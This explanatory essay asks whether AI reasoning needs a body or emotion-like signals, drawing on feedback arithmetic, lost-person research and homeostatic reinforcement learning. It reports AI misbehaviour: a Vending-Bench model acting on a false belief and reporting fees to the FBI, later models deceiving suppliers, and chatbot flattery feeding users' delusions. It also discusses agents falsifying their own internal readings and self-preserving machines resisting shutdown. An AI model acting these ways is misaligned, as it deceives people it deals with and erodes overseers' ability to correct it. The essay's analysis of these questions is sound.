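# Whether AI systems need physical feedback and emotion-like processing to reason stably and in a human-like way

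## The question, and what feedback and stability mean

Cognitive scientists and philosophers of mind ask whether an artificial intelligence needs a body, or something that works like emotion, to reason well. The spread of large language models has made the question practical. These models, which run assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mainly by predicting text. Human reasoning happens in a body that gets tired, hungry and afraid, in a physical world where bad plans have consequences. Some researchers hold that body, world and emotion keep correcting human thought, and that a system without them has nothing to stop its errors from compounding. Others think an internal estimate of how well things are going would be enough, without a body. Still others think text is enough if something outside the model checks its work, such as a test suite for a program or a proof checker for mathematics.

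### A lost hunter and a failing shop

People can persist in a mistaken idea for a long time. In *The Psychology of Lost*, a handbook chapter for Canadian search-and-rescue teams, Hill (1998) describes a habit he calls direction traveling. A lost person, typically a hunter who thinks highly of his woodcraft, becomes certain that safety lies in one direction and sets off across country, ignoring trails that lead elsewhere. Some cross railway tracks, power lines, highways and even back gardens without changing their minds, and end up in the thickest part of the woods. Retracing the route can work well, but lost people are reluctant to try it, perhaps because they think safety might be just over the next hill.

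A language model produced something similar in *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which had several models run a simulated vending-machine business. Each model started with $500, paid a fee of $2 a day, ordered goods by email and sent instructions to a helper program that stocked the machine. In the shortest run by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model treated an order as delivered before it had arrived, so the restocking failed. It searched for a support team that did not exist, wrote to unnamed executives about imminent collapse, and announced that the business had closed. When the $2 fee kept coming off its balance, it reported the charges to the FBI as an ongoing cyber crime. It answered each automatic prompt to continue by saying that there was no business to run, at one point citing the laws of physics.

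The model could easily have avoided its failure by waiting for the email confirming delivery or checking the inventory again later in the day. Another model in the same experiment, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did recover from this kind of failure. It had declared the business dead and spent hundreds of messages on complaints about its own existence before it produced a remark about the date on an old email. The date showed that the goods had arrived after its failed attempt to stock them. It then restocked and made some sales.

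The hunter is the more awkward case, because he had the body and, very likely, the strong emotions that language models lack. None of this, not even the direct physical evidence of a highway under his boots, changed his heading. Fatigue does eventually stop lost people (Hill says that searchers find most of them stationary, usually because they are exhausted, asleep or unconscious), but it doesn't correct their mistaken belief about where they are. Anyone who claims that the body keeps human reasoning on course has to explain how people come to use a bodily signal that is available to them.

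The vending-machine breakdown comes from a test of early-2025 models. Even then, Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more on average, $2,218 over five runs, than the one person who tried the task for comparison, who reached $844. One person's single run cannot show how often people would fail. Newer models do far better. On *Vending-Bench 2*, a later version from Backlund and Petersson's company, Andon Labs, that lasts a full simulated year, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of about $15,500. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, but the gap may have more to do with business sense than with derailment. The 2025 run is useful because the mechanism of the breakdown is easy to see, but it should not be taken as representative of current systems.

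### A small model of feedback

Feedback means that a system's output comes back to it as input. Positive feedback amplifies a deviation, while negative feedback counteracts it. The vending run looks like positive feedback, because each message that brought no help prompted a more desperate one.

A little arithmetic makes the idea precise. Let *b* be the size of a deviation: degrees off course, say, or the difference between the stock a shopkeeper assumes and the stock on the shelf. On each pass round the loop the deviation becomes *g* times as large, where *g* is the loop gain:

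next *b* = *g* × *b*

A modest difference in gain can determine whether a deviation grows or fades over repeated passes. Ten passes multiply the original deviation by about 6.2 when *g* = 1.2, but cut it to about a tenth when *g* = 0.8.

Now add a corrector that observes the deviation and takes off *k* times its current size:

next *b* = (*g* − *k*) × *b*

The deviation dies out only if *g* − *k* lies between −1 and 1. For a loop with *g* = 1.2, *k* must lie between 0.2 and 2.2.

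| Correction *k* | Factor *g* − *k* | Size of the deviation after ten passes, relative to the start | Course of the deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 6.2 | Grows |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.6 | Grows more slowly |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.11 | Shrinks |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0 | Gone in one pass |
| 2.0 | −0.8 | 0.11 | Swings from side to side, shrinking |
| 2.4 | −1.2 | 6.2 | Swings from side to side, growing |

More correction is better only up to a point. In the bottom row, each correction overshoots, turning an error of 10 into −12 and then 14.4. Similarly, a shopkeeper who cancels every order because one came late, then orders triple because the shelves are empty, is using negative feedback but overcorrecting, so the stock never stabilizes.

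Errors can also pile up without being amplified. In *Walking straight into circles* (2009), Jan Souman, Marc Ernst and colleagues tested the old belief that lost people walk in circles, which Hill had dismissed in 1998 as undocumented. They tracked people by satellite positioning for several hours in a large forest and in the Sahara. The walkers sometimes veered when they could see the sun, but they walked in circles only when they could not, and did so repeatedly. According to the Max Planck Society's *Walking in circles* (2009), they did not notice. Blindfolded walkers made even tighter circles, some 20 metres across or less. The same person might veer sometimes left and sometimes right, which counts against the popular explanation that one leg is longer or stronger than the other. The researchers concluded that small random errors in the senses add up until a person's sense of "straight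 ahead" is wrong.

Mathematically, this is a loop with *g* = 1 and a little fresh noise at every step. If the noise is typically one degree per step, the typical error without correction is ten degrees after 100 steps and keeps growing, because random errors grow with the square root of the number of steps. If the walker removes a fifth of the error at each step, the typical error levels off at about 1.7 degrees, however long the walk lasts. Even weak correction is enough to stop the error from growing indefinitely, provided the walker knows which way is straight ahead.

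Physical feedback consists of signals from the material consequences of a system's own actions, which reach it through sensors or a body. The blindfolded walkers had plenty of it from their muscles, joints and organs of balance, but they still walked in circles because those signals carried the noise that was accumulating. The sun kept the other walkers straight because its position doesn't depend on the walker's mistakes. It was an independent check, meaning a signal that the reasoner did not produce itself about the quality of a step. Independent checks can be physical, like the sun, or non-physical, like a program test or a friend's objection. *The effect of step size on straight-line orientation* (Khaldy, Peleg and colleagues, 2019), a study of dung beetles, draws the same contrast for animals in general. With internal signals alone, the error of each stride accumulates into a curved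 path, but an external compass cue lets the animal correct it.

A corrector can also pull towards the wrong place. Engineers call the value at which it aims the set point. If the true course is 0 and the set point is *s*, the loop becomes

next *b* = *g* × *b* − *k* × (*b* − *s*)

If *g* = 1.2, *k* = 0.7 and the set point is ten degrees off, a walker who starts with no error drifts to 14 degrees off course and stays there. (The error settles beyond ten because the loop's amplification pushes it outwards while the corrector pulls it back.) If something nudges the walker away from that heading, the loop brings the walker back to it. This makes the heading an attractor, a state towards which a repeated process moves from many starting points. The loop is stable in the sense that disturbances die out, but it keeps the walker on the wrong heading. Hill's direction travelers seem to fit this description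 better than that of a runaway loop, because they hold a steady course and treat a trail leading another way as what needs correcting.

The arithmetic is only an illustration, and nobody has measured a lost hunter's gain. Errors in real reasoning are not single numbers, the gain changes from moment to moment, and growth has limits. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, sent a supplier daily ultimatums with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second, which left little room to escalate further. A run like that may settle into repetition instead of escalating indefinitely.

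### Body and emotion

Several terms from the study of minds recur in this debate. Grounding is the connection between a system's symbols or internal states and the things they are about. In the vending run, the model could have grounded the word "delivered" by checking the stock with an inventory tool, but it did not do so when it mattered. Homeostasis means keeping internal variables, such as temperature or energy, within the range a system needs to survive. Interoception means sensing the body's internal state.

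Hunger involves both homeostasis and interoception. Steven Byrnes, who writes on neuroscience and AI safety, describes a group of hunger neurons in the hypothalamus. A hormone from the empty stomach excites them, and signals from a full gut and from fat cells inhibit them. Their output makes eating attractive, dulls long-term concerns about injury and saves energy that the body would otherwise use for heat. He regards this as feedback control but finds no clear set point or comparison inside it, so regulation in living things is messier than the arithmetic above.

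Emotion-like processing refers to internal states through which a system appraises a situation as good or bad and adjusts its attention, choices or effort accordingly. A system may have such states whether or not it feels anything, so evidence about how they function does not settle whether it has feelings. Whether its reasoning stays stable depends on what these states do.

Byrnes argues that emotions are not simply error signals that rise when something is wrong and fall once the person has put it right. Angry people tend to think up further reasons to be angry, and anxious people ruminate on why everything is doomed. In feedback terms, that is a gain above 1. His evidence is everyday observation, but many readers will recognise it from their own experience. Hill's account of lost people is consistent with this view. Moderate arousal helps thinking, while intense arousal scatters it and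 narrows what a person notices, so a frightened walker may fail to recognise a familiar place. From interviewing scores of people soon after rescue, Hill also had the strong impression that those lost in company were calmer and more rational, although his study of group searches had no data on emotion to test this. Emotion can therefore either steady or destabilise thinking, so the claim that reasoning needs emotion has to specify which emotions and at what strength.

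### Stable, correct and human-like

Reasoning is stable when errors, moods or fixations shrink or stay bounded over many steps. It is correct when it reaches the right answer. It is human-like when it resembles how people reason, including their mistakes. People often confuse these three properties, which can make an argument that a machine needs a body look stronger than it is.

Stable reasoning can be wrong, as the hunter's was. A model can also perform well on average and still be unstable in a few runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best average result in the original vending test, but also one of its most dramatic collapses. Reasoning can be human-like without being stable or correct, as when a person panics in the woods. And a model that stays on task may still behave badly. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models ended the simulated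 year with far more money than they started with, and that all three deceived their suppliers.

Each property needs its own test. An experimenter can test stability by planting an error early in the reasoning and seeing whether it grows. Testing correctness requires an answer key, and testing human-likeness requires data from people doing the same task. A system could be stable simply by never revising its conclusions, so a useful measure of stability must also reward responsiveness. *MerchantBench*, a test in which language models run an online shop, defines long-term coherence as keeping behaviour purposeful over a long period while adapting decisions to new evidence.

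### Embodied cognition, and three meanings of "need"

The research tradition behind the question is embodied cognition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* describes a broad programme, with roots in psychology, philosophy and robotics among other fields, whose members agree that mainstream cognitive science has underrated the body by treating the mind as a computer located in the brain. Its members make claims of quite different strength. One is that the kind of body an organism has limits the concepts it can acquire, so that creatures with different bodies would understand the world differently; this bears on human-like reasoning more than on stability. Another is that cognitive science should give up notions such as symbol and inference altogether. A third is that the body is literally part of the cognitive system. Critics reply that the body merely influences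 thinking and is no part of it. Newen and Gallagher (2026), in *4E Cognition*, explain that dispute with a car: a motor is part of what makes something a car, while fuel only makes it run. (The four Es are the theses that cognition is embodied, embedded in an environment, enacted through action, and extended into tools.)

The dispute over whether bodily signals are the motor or the fuel of good reasoning settles less than it seems to for someone building a machine. Even if they are only the fuel, a system without them might be as stuck as a car with an empty tank. The practical question is what happens to the reasoning when the signals are missing, and at what stage they go missing.

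A reasoner may need a signal only while learning. Someone who loses their sight as an adult, for example, can still reason about colours. Or the reasoner may need the signal during the reasoning itself, however good the training was. *Effect of orienteering experience on walking and running* reports that trained orienteers and track and field athletes strayed by similar angles when they tried to keep a straight line without sight or hearing. On this test, the orienteers' years of practice at finding their way did not make up for being unable to see it. Or the signal may merely help, as pen and paper help with long sums that a patient person could do without them.

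These claims have different consequences for AI. If physical feedback matters only during learning, a developer could supply it in training and then run the finished model on text alone. If reasoning needs it at every step, the deployed system must have sensors or some equivalent for as long as it runs. If it merely helps, the developer can decide whether the benefit justifies the cost. An experiment in which a sensor improves a model's score supports only the claim that sensors help, unless the experimenters also show that nothing else would have produced the same improvement.

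### What "trained on text" now means

Developers usually train a language model in stages. They first train a neural network to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers after each batch of predictions. The resulting model can continue almost any document but is not yet a good assistant. To make it one, developers use post-training, in which they show it examples of good answers and adjust it towards the answers that people or other models prefer. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to high scores. The score may come from a person, another model, or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Some reinforcement learning methods also train a value function, which estimates how well things will turn out from the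 present state.

Text-only training strictly means training on written language, with no images, sound, sensors or action in the physical world. Few leading systems now fit that description. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, as a vision-language model that takes in both text and images. When such a model reasons well, images and automatic checks may have contributed, so its success does not show that text alone was enough. Failures are hard to interpret for the same reason. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could also take in images, so its letters to the FBI are not clear evidence that text alone is insufficient.

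Images are not physical feedback. A photograph of a stocked shelf does not result from anything the model did, and it does not change in response to the model's actions. A failed program test is closer in one respect, because it results from the model's own action, but it does not involve a body. A cleaner experiment would compare models that differ in only one ingredient: images, a body to act with, or a checker that the model cannot persuade.

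## The case that reasoning needs a body with something at stake

Most researchers who want to give machines bodies hope to get understanding, feeling or kindness from them, and steady reasoning comes up only in passing. Anyone who wants the argument that a body keeps reasoning on course has to assemble it from several authors. It runs as follows:

1. Reasoning builds on its own earlier output, so an early error can grow.
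2. A living body supplies corrections that no amount of argument will remove.
3. An organism heeds these corrections because its survival depends on them.
4. A system trained on text has neither the corrections nor anything at stake.
5. Its reasoning will therefore be unstable, or at any rate unlike ours.

The vending-machine run shows how an error can grow. Hunger is an everyday example of a correction that argument can't stop, since someone who is fasting can have excellent reasons not to eat and still get hungrier. On this view, such signals affect behavior because survival depends on them. A wall thermometer's reading is also unaffected by what anyone thinks, but people can ignore it for years, whereas an animal that ignores its own temperature dies.

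The "or" makes the conclusion easier to defend than it looks, since a chess program reasons stably but very unlike a person.

Ishita's *The Ontic-Epistemic Distinction* (2026) comes closest to making the whole argument on its own. For a bacterium, a rising concentration of sugar means food, and a bacterium that mistakes poison for food may die. A person who misunderstands the word "fire" may get burned. A language model that makes something up faces no comparable consequence. At most, training adjusts its parameters. On Ishita's account, the model therefore produces the probable word whether or not it fits the facts, and Ishita expects such a system to be fluent but brittle.

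The evidence for brittleness is weaker than the argument. Ishita cites a plateau in scores on ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles designed to resist memorisation, but newer models have scored much higher on the original version. Ishita also cites the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned from its training text that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer may fail to work out who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. This gap is real but has no obvious connection with having something at stake. It might instead arise because these models learn by predicting text in one direction.

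### Machines that can come to harm

The proposal to give machines something to lose predates ChatGPT (2022). Man and Damasio (2019) made it in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*. Antonio Damasio is a neurologist known for his studies of patients with brain damage. They begin with the common definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and ask whose goals these are. They answer that in a living thing, the goal of staying alive ranks above the others, and feelings are the mental expression of how well the body is managing it. A machine that regulated itself similarly might acquire a motive of its own and a new way to judge its behaviour.

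They would build such machines from soft materials, for example with a skin that senses tears and leaks. Nerdist quotes them as starting the design by "paradoxically, introducing vulnerability", where other engineers might add armour or processing power. Of the benefits they predict for these proposed machines, the most directly relevant to reasoning is better functioning across a range of environments.

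*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) defines vulnerability as a circular relationship in which the state of the body affects the ability to look after it, so an animal becomes less able to care for itself as its condition worsens. A starving animal, for example, may be too weak to hunt. In a feedback loop, this means that the correction *k* shrinks as the deviation grows. If the loop has a gain of 1.2 and a healthy animal corrects with *k* = 0.4, the deviation shrinks by a fifth on each pass (1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8). If weakness cuts *k* to 0.1, the deviation grows by a tenth (1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1). Vulnerability is therefore a source of runaway loops. It gives an animal a strong reason to correct early, but whether the animal does so depends on what else it has.

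In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) explains how organisms came to have something at stake. A living system has to keep rebuilding its own parts, and it dies if the process stops. Natural selection eliminated organisms that acted in ways that endangered their survival. The survivors carry internal stand-ins for selection, which Heylighen, following the psychologist Donald Campbell, calls vicarious selectors. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Selectors that evolved later respond to earlier signs of harm. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn bush, while the sight of the bush lets it avoid the pain. These selectors form a hierarchy, which in people extends up to concepts, methods of reasoning and social norms. This account lets the bodily argument connect needs such as hunger to thought, because it treats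 thinking as the top layer of a system for staying alive.

Heylighen agrees that language models have no such system. A data centre needs electricity, but its staff look after the supply, which plays no part in the model's decisions. Yet Heylighen rejects the conclusion that the model's thinking must lack direction, because models absorb human values along with human knowledge from text, and this lets them focus on what is relevant to a problem. These values are "acquired preferences" rather than the inherent values that people have. A defender of the bodily argument can reply that acquired values may not hold under pressure, and Heylighen concedes that they are less persistent than biological ones.

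Heylighen worries more about flattery. Because developers select models that please their users, a chatbot may confirm a person's unrealistic beliefs and encourage the person to go further, in some cases leading to psychosis or suicide. In those cases, the person had a body and everything to lose, but that did not stop the runaway loop between person and chatbot.

In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), again including Damasio, try to define vulnerability in terms an engineer could program. Their agent is part of the environment it acts in, so the environment can damage its sensors, its limbs and even the rule by which it chooses actions. The agent is also mortal, meaning that it can enter states that no action leads out of. Short of death, changes vary in how reversible they are. Putting the lid back on a glass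 jar is easy, for example, while repairing a shattered jar is much harder.

An agent that must avoid terminal states for a long time has reason to keep its options open. Christov-Moore and colleagues measure these options as empowerment, roughly the variety of future states that the agent can bring about and perceive, which is zero for a dead agent. They expect an agent that pursues empowerment to develop good causal models of the world, be cautious about drastic steps, and care for others whose fortunes are tied to its own.

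They also describe how a bodily stake might correct thinking. When the agent predicts that its prospects are getting worse and cannot quickly fix this, the prediction acts as stress, a signal that its model of the world or its way of choosing actions needs to change. Severe stress opens more of the system to change. On this account, a cold and hungry walker should begin to doubt the map in his head. Hill's direction travelers were under plenty of stress but kept to their heading, so a reasoner cannot learn from stress alone which belief to revise.

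### External and internal embodiment

*Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to the systems behind today's assistants. Damasio, the neuroscientist Marco Iacoboni and Srini Narayanan of Google DeepMind are among the co-authors, and the journal *Neuron* later published a version of the paper. They define external embodiment as interaction with the world, such as perceiving a room, planning a movement or opening a cabinet. Internal embodiment is the continuous modelling of the agent's own internal state, which in animals includes interoception and homeostasis. Robotics has concentrated on the external kind, and they write that nobody has yet given a multimodal language model the internal kind in the biological sense.

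Kadambi and colleagues argue that a robot with a camera and a good gripper would still lack something essential, data from inside the body. They hold that these interoceptive signals differ in kind from data about the world, partly because they bear directly on whether the organism stays intact. They also draw on predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and works to reduce the mismatch. Sights and sounds can vary widely without threatening life, so the brain can hold its predictions about them loosely. Body temperature has to stay within a narrow range, so the brain must hold that prediction tightly. A person whose temperature has climbed to 39 °C needs to bring it down, rather than revise the prediction as they would on seeing rain when they expected sunshine. Kadambi and colleagues conclude that interoception is data an organism must actively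 control, not just another input alongside text and images.

This account explains why nobody can reason a fever away, but it explains less well how a fever would improve anyone's reasoning about something else. The anatomy helps a little. Kadambi and colleagues point out that signals from the organs reach the insula and the anterior cingulate, and that these interoceptive areas connect with regions involved in movement. Bodily states can therefore influence action, but the connections alone do not show that this influence makes thinking more accurate.

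For machines, they propose internal variables such as energy, thermal stress and arousal that would change over time and alter what the system finds rewarding. UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual 'body'*, a press release on the *Neuron* paper, describes a looser version in which the variables need not copy biology and could track uncertainty, processing load and confidence. In the same release, Iacoboni says that a system without internal costs has "no intrinsic reason to avoid overconfident errors, resist manipulation or behave consistently". This is the most direct statement anyone in the group has made of the argument that reasoning needs something at stake.

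Their preprint proposes benchmarks of three kinds:

- In simulated homeostatic tasks, a model would have energy and temperature to look after, along with stressors such as pain. It would have to rest or look for food even when this conflicted with its assigned task.
- In prosocial tasks, the internal state of one agent would affect another's, and testers would watch for sharing and help.
- Tests of self-monitoring would ask whether a model can track its own internal states. Kadambi and colleagues warn that self-criticism is not enough, because a model that criticises its last answer is only reading text it has already produced. They add that models seem to prefer their own output to that of other models, which would make self-criticism a weak corrector.

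None of these would test stable reasoning itself. A model could regulate its simulated energy perfectly while an arithmetic error spread through everything it wrote. The preprint's closest thing to direct evidence comes from small neural networks with no body, which became more efficient and performed better when they learned to predict their own internal representations alongside an ordinary classification task.

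### Reward as the return to a set point

The idea that a body gives an agent its goals has an exact mathematical form. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) set out to combine theories from physiology and reinforcement learning. Physiologists described how the body corrects deviations but said little about how an animal learns a complicated strategy for finding food. Reinforcement learning theorists took the reward as given and explained how an agent learns to collect it.

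They define drive as the distance between the body's present state and its set point, and reward as the reduction in drive that an action brings about:

reward = drive before − drive after

Suppose the only variable is body temperature, with a set point of 37 °C, and drive is the difference in degrees between the current temperature and the set point. At 39 the drive is 2. Cooling to 38 lowers it to 1 and gives a reward of 1, and cooling again to 37 gives another 1. Staying at 37 gives no reward, and warming back up to 38 gives a reward of −1. This agent can't gain more reward by cooling past 37, unlike an agent that gets a point for every degree of cooling.

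However, rewards of this kind cancel out over a round trip, so an agent that just adds them up has no reason to prefer a safe path to a dangerous one if both end in the same place. Keramati and Gutkin prove that seeking reward amounts to keeping the body stable only if the agent discounts the future, counting later rewards for less than earlier ones. The table compares two ways of getting from 39 to 37 when each step's reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before.

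| Temperatures | Reward at each step | Plain total | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 → 38 → 37 → 37 | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 39 → 41 → 38 → 37 | −2, 3, 1 | 2 | 1.51 |

The general result follows from collecting terms. If *D*₀ is the drive at the start, *D*₁ the drive after one step, and *γ* the discount factor (0.9 in the table), then

discounted reward = *D*₀ − (1 − *γ*) × (*D*₁ + *γD*₂ + *γ*²*D*₃ + …)

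The agent cannot change *D*₀, so it can get more reward only by making later deviations smaller, preferably as early as possible. The benefit of doing this early shrinks as *γ* approaches 1. With *γ* = 0.99, the direct path beats the detour through 41 °C by only 0.04, compared with 0.39 before. Planning over long periods requires a *γ* close to 1, which also weakens the penalty for a dangerous detour. An engineer could add a separate penalty for dying, but the definition of reward by itself doesn't include one.

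Homeostatic agents can also learn to prevent a disturbance by acting before it happens, though they overcorrect if it never comes. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which animals received daily injections of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, each time after a warning cue. Their temperature dropped markedly on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared by the eighth. On the ninth day the cue came without ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. In a simulation, agents that could either warm themselves at the cue or do nothing learned to warm themselves, and their temperature also rose too high when the ethanol didn't follow.

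### What simulated agents have done

Yoshida and Man used this kind of reward to study when one agent will help another. Their simplest set-up imitates experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food and at each step either eats it or passes it to a Partner that can do nothing for itself. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low at each step, and it then stays low until the agent gets food. The run ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

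The Possessor learned under four conditions. In one it looked after its own energy and had no information about the Partner's. In another it could also observe the Partner's energy, which Yoshida and Man call cognitive empathy. In the condition they call affective empathy it could not observe the Partner's energy, but half of the Partner's drive counted as its own:

Possessor's total drive = own drive + 0.5 × Partner's drive

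Possessors learned to keep both agents alive only when their drives were coupled to their Partners' drives. Without coupling, a Possessor that could see its Partner starving rarely passed food. With coupling alone, Possessors passed food often and indiscriminately. With both coupling and observation, they passed it more selectively, favoring times when the Partner was low on energy.

The result held when the Possessor had to fetch food and carry it along a row of five positions, and again when two agents moved freely over a field. In the field, an agent whose energy fell too low could no longer move, and in one run a coupled agent collected food and brought it to its stranded partner. Yoshida and Man also hid the Partner's energy level from the Possessor and showed it an outward "expression" instead, which the Possessor learned to interpret by studying how its own expressions matched its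 own states. In the row of five positions, Possessors that could only interpret the expression kept the pair alive for about 350 steps on average, compared with about 2,100 for coupled ones and between 2,600 and 2,800 for those with both coupling and observation.

These results cast doubt on the claim that shared danger leads to care. The Partner's starvation ended the run for both agents, yet an uncoupled Possessor still did not share. Yoshida and Man define the reward by changes in drive, with no separate penalty for a run that ends early, so the Possessor had less to lose than a real monkey would. Care appeared once the designers had written the Partner's need into the Possessor's reward. The "body" was a number in a computer, and the care came from the reward term. The designers could have used the same method to write in anything else, including the number of errors in a proof.

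Christov-Moore and colleagues cite other simulations in support of their proposal. In some, agents that used their internal state to switch between behaviours outperformed standard designs, especially in complex environments. In others, agents that maximised the variety of their future actions and states went straight for food when their energy was low and explored when it was not. One of these agents gave up some of its own freedom of action to let a simulated pet move about more. Christov-Moore and colleagues stress that it had no explicit goal of helping, but its designers had included the pet's states among those it took into account, which looks like a form of coupling.

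All these agents regulate energy, move about and share food, but they don't carry a chain of reasoning through hundreds of steps. Nobody tested whether hunger would remove a false belief planted in one of them. The simulations show that a set point can organise behaviour, which makes the bodily argument more plausible but doesn't test its conclusion.

### A set point without a body

If a number in a computer can play the part of a body, the argument no longer shows that reasoning needs a physical one. Ishita replies that a simulated stake may not be a stake, just as a perfect simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make the computer wet. But Ishita accepts that some processes survive simulation, since a simulated addition of 2 and 2 is an addition. Regulation seems to be one of these processes. If a simulated energy level changes what an agent does, so that its deviations shrink, then the agent's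 behaviour is regulated, whether or not the agent understands or feels anything.

Ishita's own definition could be met without a body. It requires that errors in a system's representations have consequences for its "persistence or goal achievement", and a programming assistant whose code fails its tests has failed to achieve its goal. Man and Damasio would object that the goal belongs to the user, and Heylighen likewise distinguishes a system's own goals from those it is given. That distinction may matter a great deal for whether a machine cares about anything, but it matters less for whether an early mistake persists through its later work.

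Training complicates the claim that nothing happens to a model that gets things wrong. Heylighen describes reinforcement learning as a form of vicarious selection, a faster version of the trial and error that shaped living things. A model cannot avoid an adjustment to its parameters by arguing against it. After training, developers usually freeze those parameters, so a mistake in conversation changes only the text that follows. Ishita's complaint therefore applies much more strongly to a finished model in use than to one still in training.

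A physical body may still have one practical advantage in being hard to tamper with. An agent that can write to its own memory could set its energy reading to the ideal value while its actual energy runs out. People do something similar when they take painkillers, but they cannot remove their need for food by changing what they believe about it. An engineer could get the same protection without a body by keeping the variable on a separate machine that the agent cannot alter.

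Bodily signals also carry information mainly about the body. A signal can correct an error only if it varies with the error, and most of what people reason about, such as tax law or prime numbers, has little effect on hunger or body temperature. Heylighen's hierarchy offers a way around this problem because its higher selectors respond to imagined and abstract dangers. But those selectors are learned associations, concepts and norms, and a model might also learn some of them from text.

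### Modest appetites and unlimited precautions

Homeostatic agents can have reason to stockpile without limit, even though they seem modest because reward stops at the set point. In Yoshida and Man's row of five positions, either too much or too little energy ended a run. But that limit applies to what the agent consumes, and a cautious agent also has reason to prepare for shortages. Suppose it faces a 10% chance of running short next winter, and each extra store of food halves the risk. The first store lowers it to 5%, and the second to 2.5%. No store brings the risk to zero, so another one always reduces the expected deviation from the set point a little. The agent therefore has reason to keep gathering unless gathering has a drawback.

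Empowerment makes the difficulty more pressing because it has no set point, and an agent can always use more options. Christov-Moore and colleagues answer that taking options from others tends to backfire over long periods, because cooperating agents can reach more futures together than any of them can alone. They say this holds only if the agents depend on one another enough. A machine that needed people for its electricity and repairs might meet that condition for a while and then stop meeting it.

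Researchers who largely agree that current models have nothing at stake disagree about whether this makes them safer. Heylighen thinks the struggle for survival that gave organisms their values also gave them an appetite for resources and power, and is reassured that language models never went through it. Iacoboni regards the absence of internal costs as a safety problem. He and his colleagues expect bodily mechanisms to serve as guardrails that favour empathic responses, according to USC Chan, the University of Southern California division where some of them work.

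### When the stake bends the judgment

A stake gives a reasoner a motive to be right only where being right protects what is at stake. In the feedback arithmetic, survival sets the point the corrector pulls towards, and that point need not be the truth. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, for example, an animal can't wait until it has digested a mouthful to learn how much good the food did, so it estimates the benefit from taste and smell. Very palatable food inflates the estimate, and the animal overeats, even though the signal is bodily and the animal has a real stake in getting it right.

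Heylighen answers that natural selection weeds out organisms whose selectors systematically mislead them. But this takes many generations and corrects only mistakes that reduce survival or reproduction. False beliefs that are harmless or comforting can last indefinitely. A newly built machine would also lack that evolutionary history, so its designers would have to choose its set points, and they might choose badly.

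The daily fee was a crude equivalent of a metabolism for the vending-machine business. It did not keep Claude 3.5 Sonnet's attention on the stock, and the model's false story about cyber crime centred on it. A defender of the bodily view could fairly reply that the money was only text to the model, which had never learned to depend on it. Even so, the run shows that adding a running cost to a task is not enough to make a system check its facts.

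Shutdown is the hardest case for this view. If engineers find a fault in a self-preserving machine and ask it whether they should switch it off, the machine may know more about the fault than anyone, but it also has the most to lose from an honest answer. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a motive to persist might resist shutdown or correction, but argue that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous. They add that a vulnerable agent may accept correction more readily because it shares our priorities. However, people already share one another's vulnerability, and many still take correction badly.

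## The case that reasoning needs an emotion-like value signal

A body is one way to make an agent notice that something is going wrong, but some researchers think the noticing itself is what matters. They think emotion is important to reasoning because it provides an early assessment of whether a course of action is going well, interrupts when something needs attention, and ends deliberation. On this view, a program could perform the same functions without a body.

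### Emotion as an interrupt

In 1963 the psychologist Ulric Neisser complained that computer programs lacked basic features of human thought, including its link with feelings and its service of several motives at once. Herbert Simon, who had helped write some of the early programs, responded in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967). He described the mind as a processor that handles only a few things at a time and works through a hierarchy of goals. For example, walking to the 1400 block of a street consists of walking single blocks and crossing intersections, and walking a block consists of taking steps.

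Each of these routines needs a rule for when to stop. A routine may stop when it has reached its goal, come close enough, run out of time, or tried everything on its list and failed. Simon calls the last two rules impatience and discouragement, but he doesn't count them as emotions. A chess program follows the impatience rule when it runs out of time and plays the best move it has found so far.

Stopping rules are too slow for emergencies. A cook who finishes the sauce before putting out a burning towel may let the fire spread. Simon therefore adds a noticing process that runs alongside the main work and can interrupt the current goal. He identifies emotion with this interruption. Events in the surroundings, such as a loud noise, can trigger it, as can bodily needs such as thirst and anxious associations in memory.

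Simon regards bodily arousal as a result of the interruption rather than its cause. He cites evidence that animals still show normal emotional behaviour after surgery has destroyed many of the connections between the brain and the autonomic nervous system, which controls functions such as heart rate. This supports the case for doing without a body, but one of his three sources of alarm is the body's needs, so a system without a body would have to rely on the other two.

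Alarms can also do harm. Simon notes that beginners at a skill often overcorrect when something interrupts them, and the overcorrection causes another interruption. In the feedback arithmetic, this happens when *k* is too large. If a strong alarm keeps going off, the person can't organise a response to what triggered it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's repeated complaints about the daily fee look outwardly similar.

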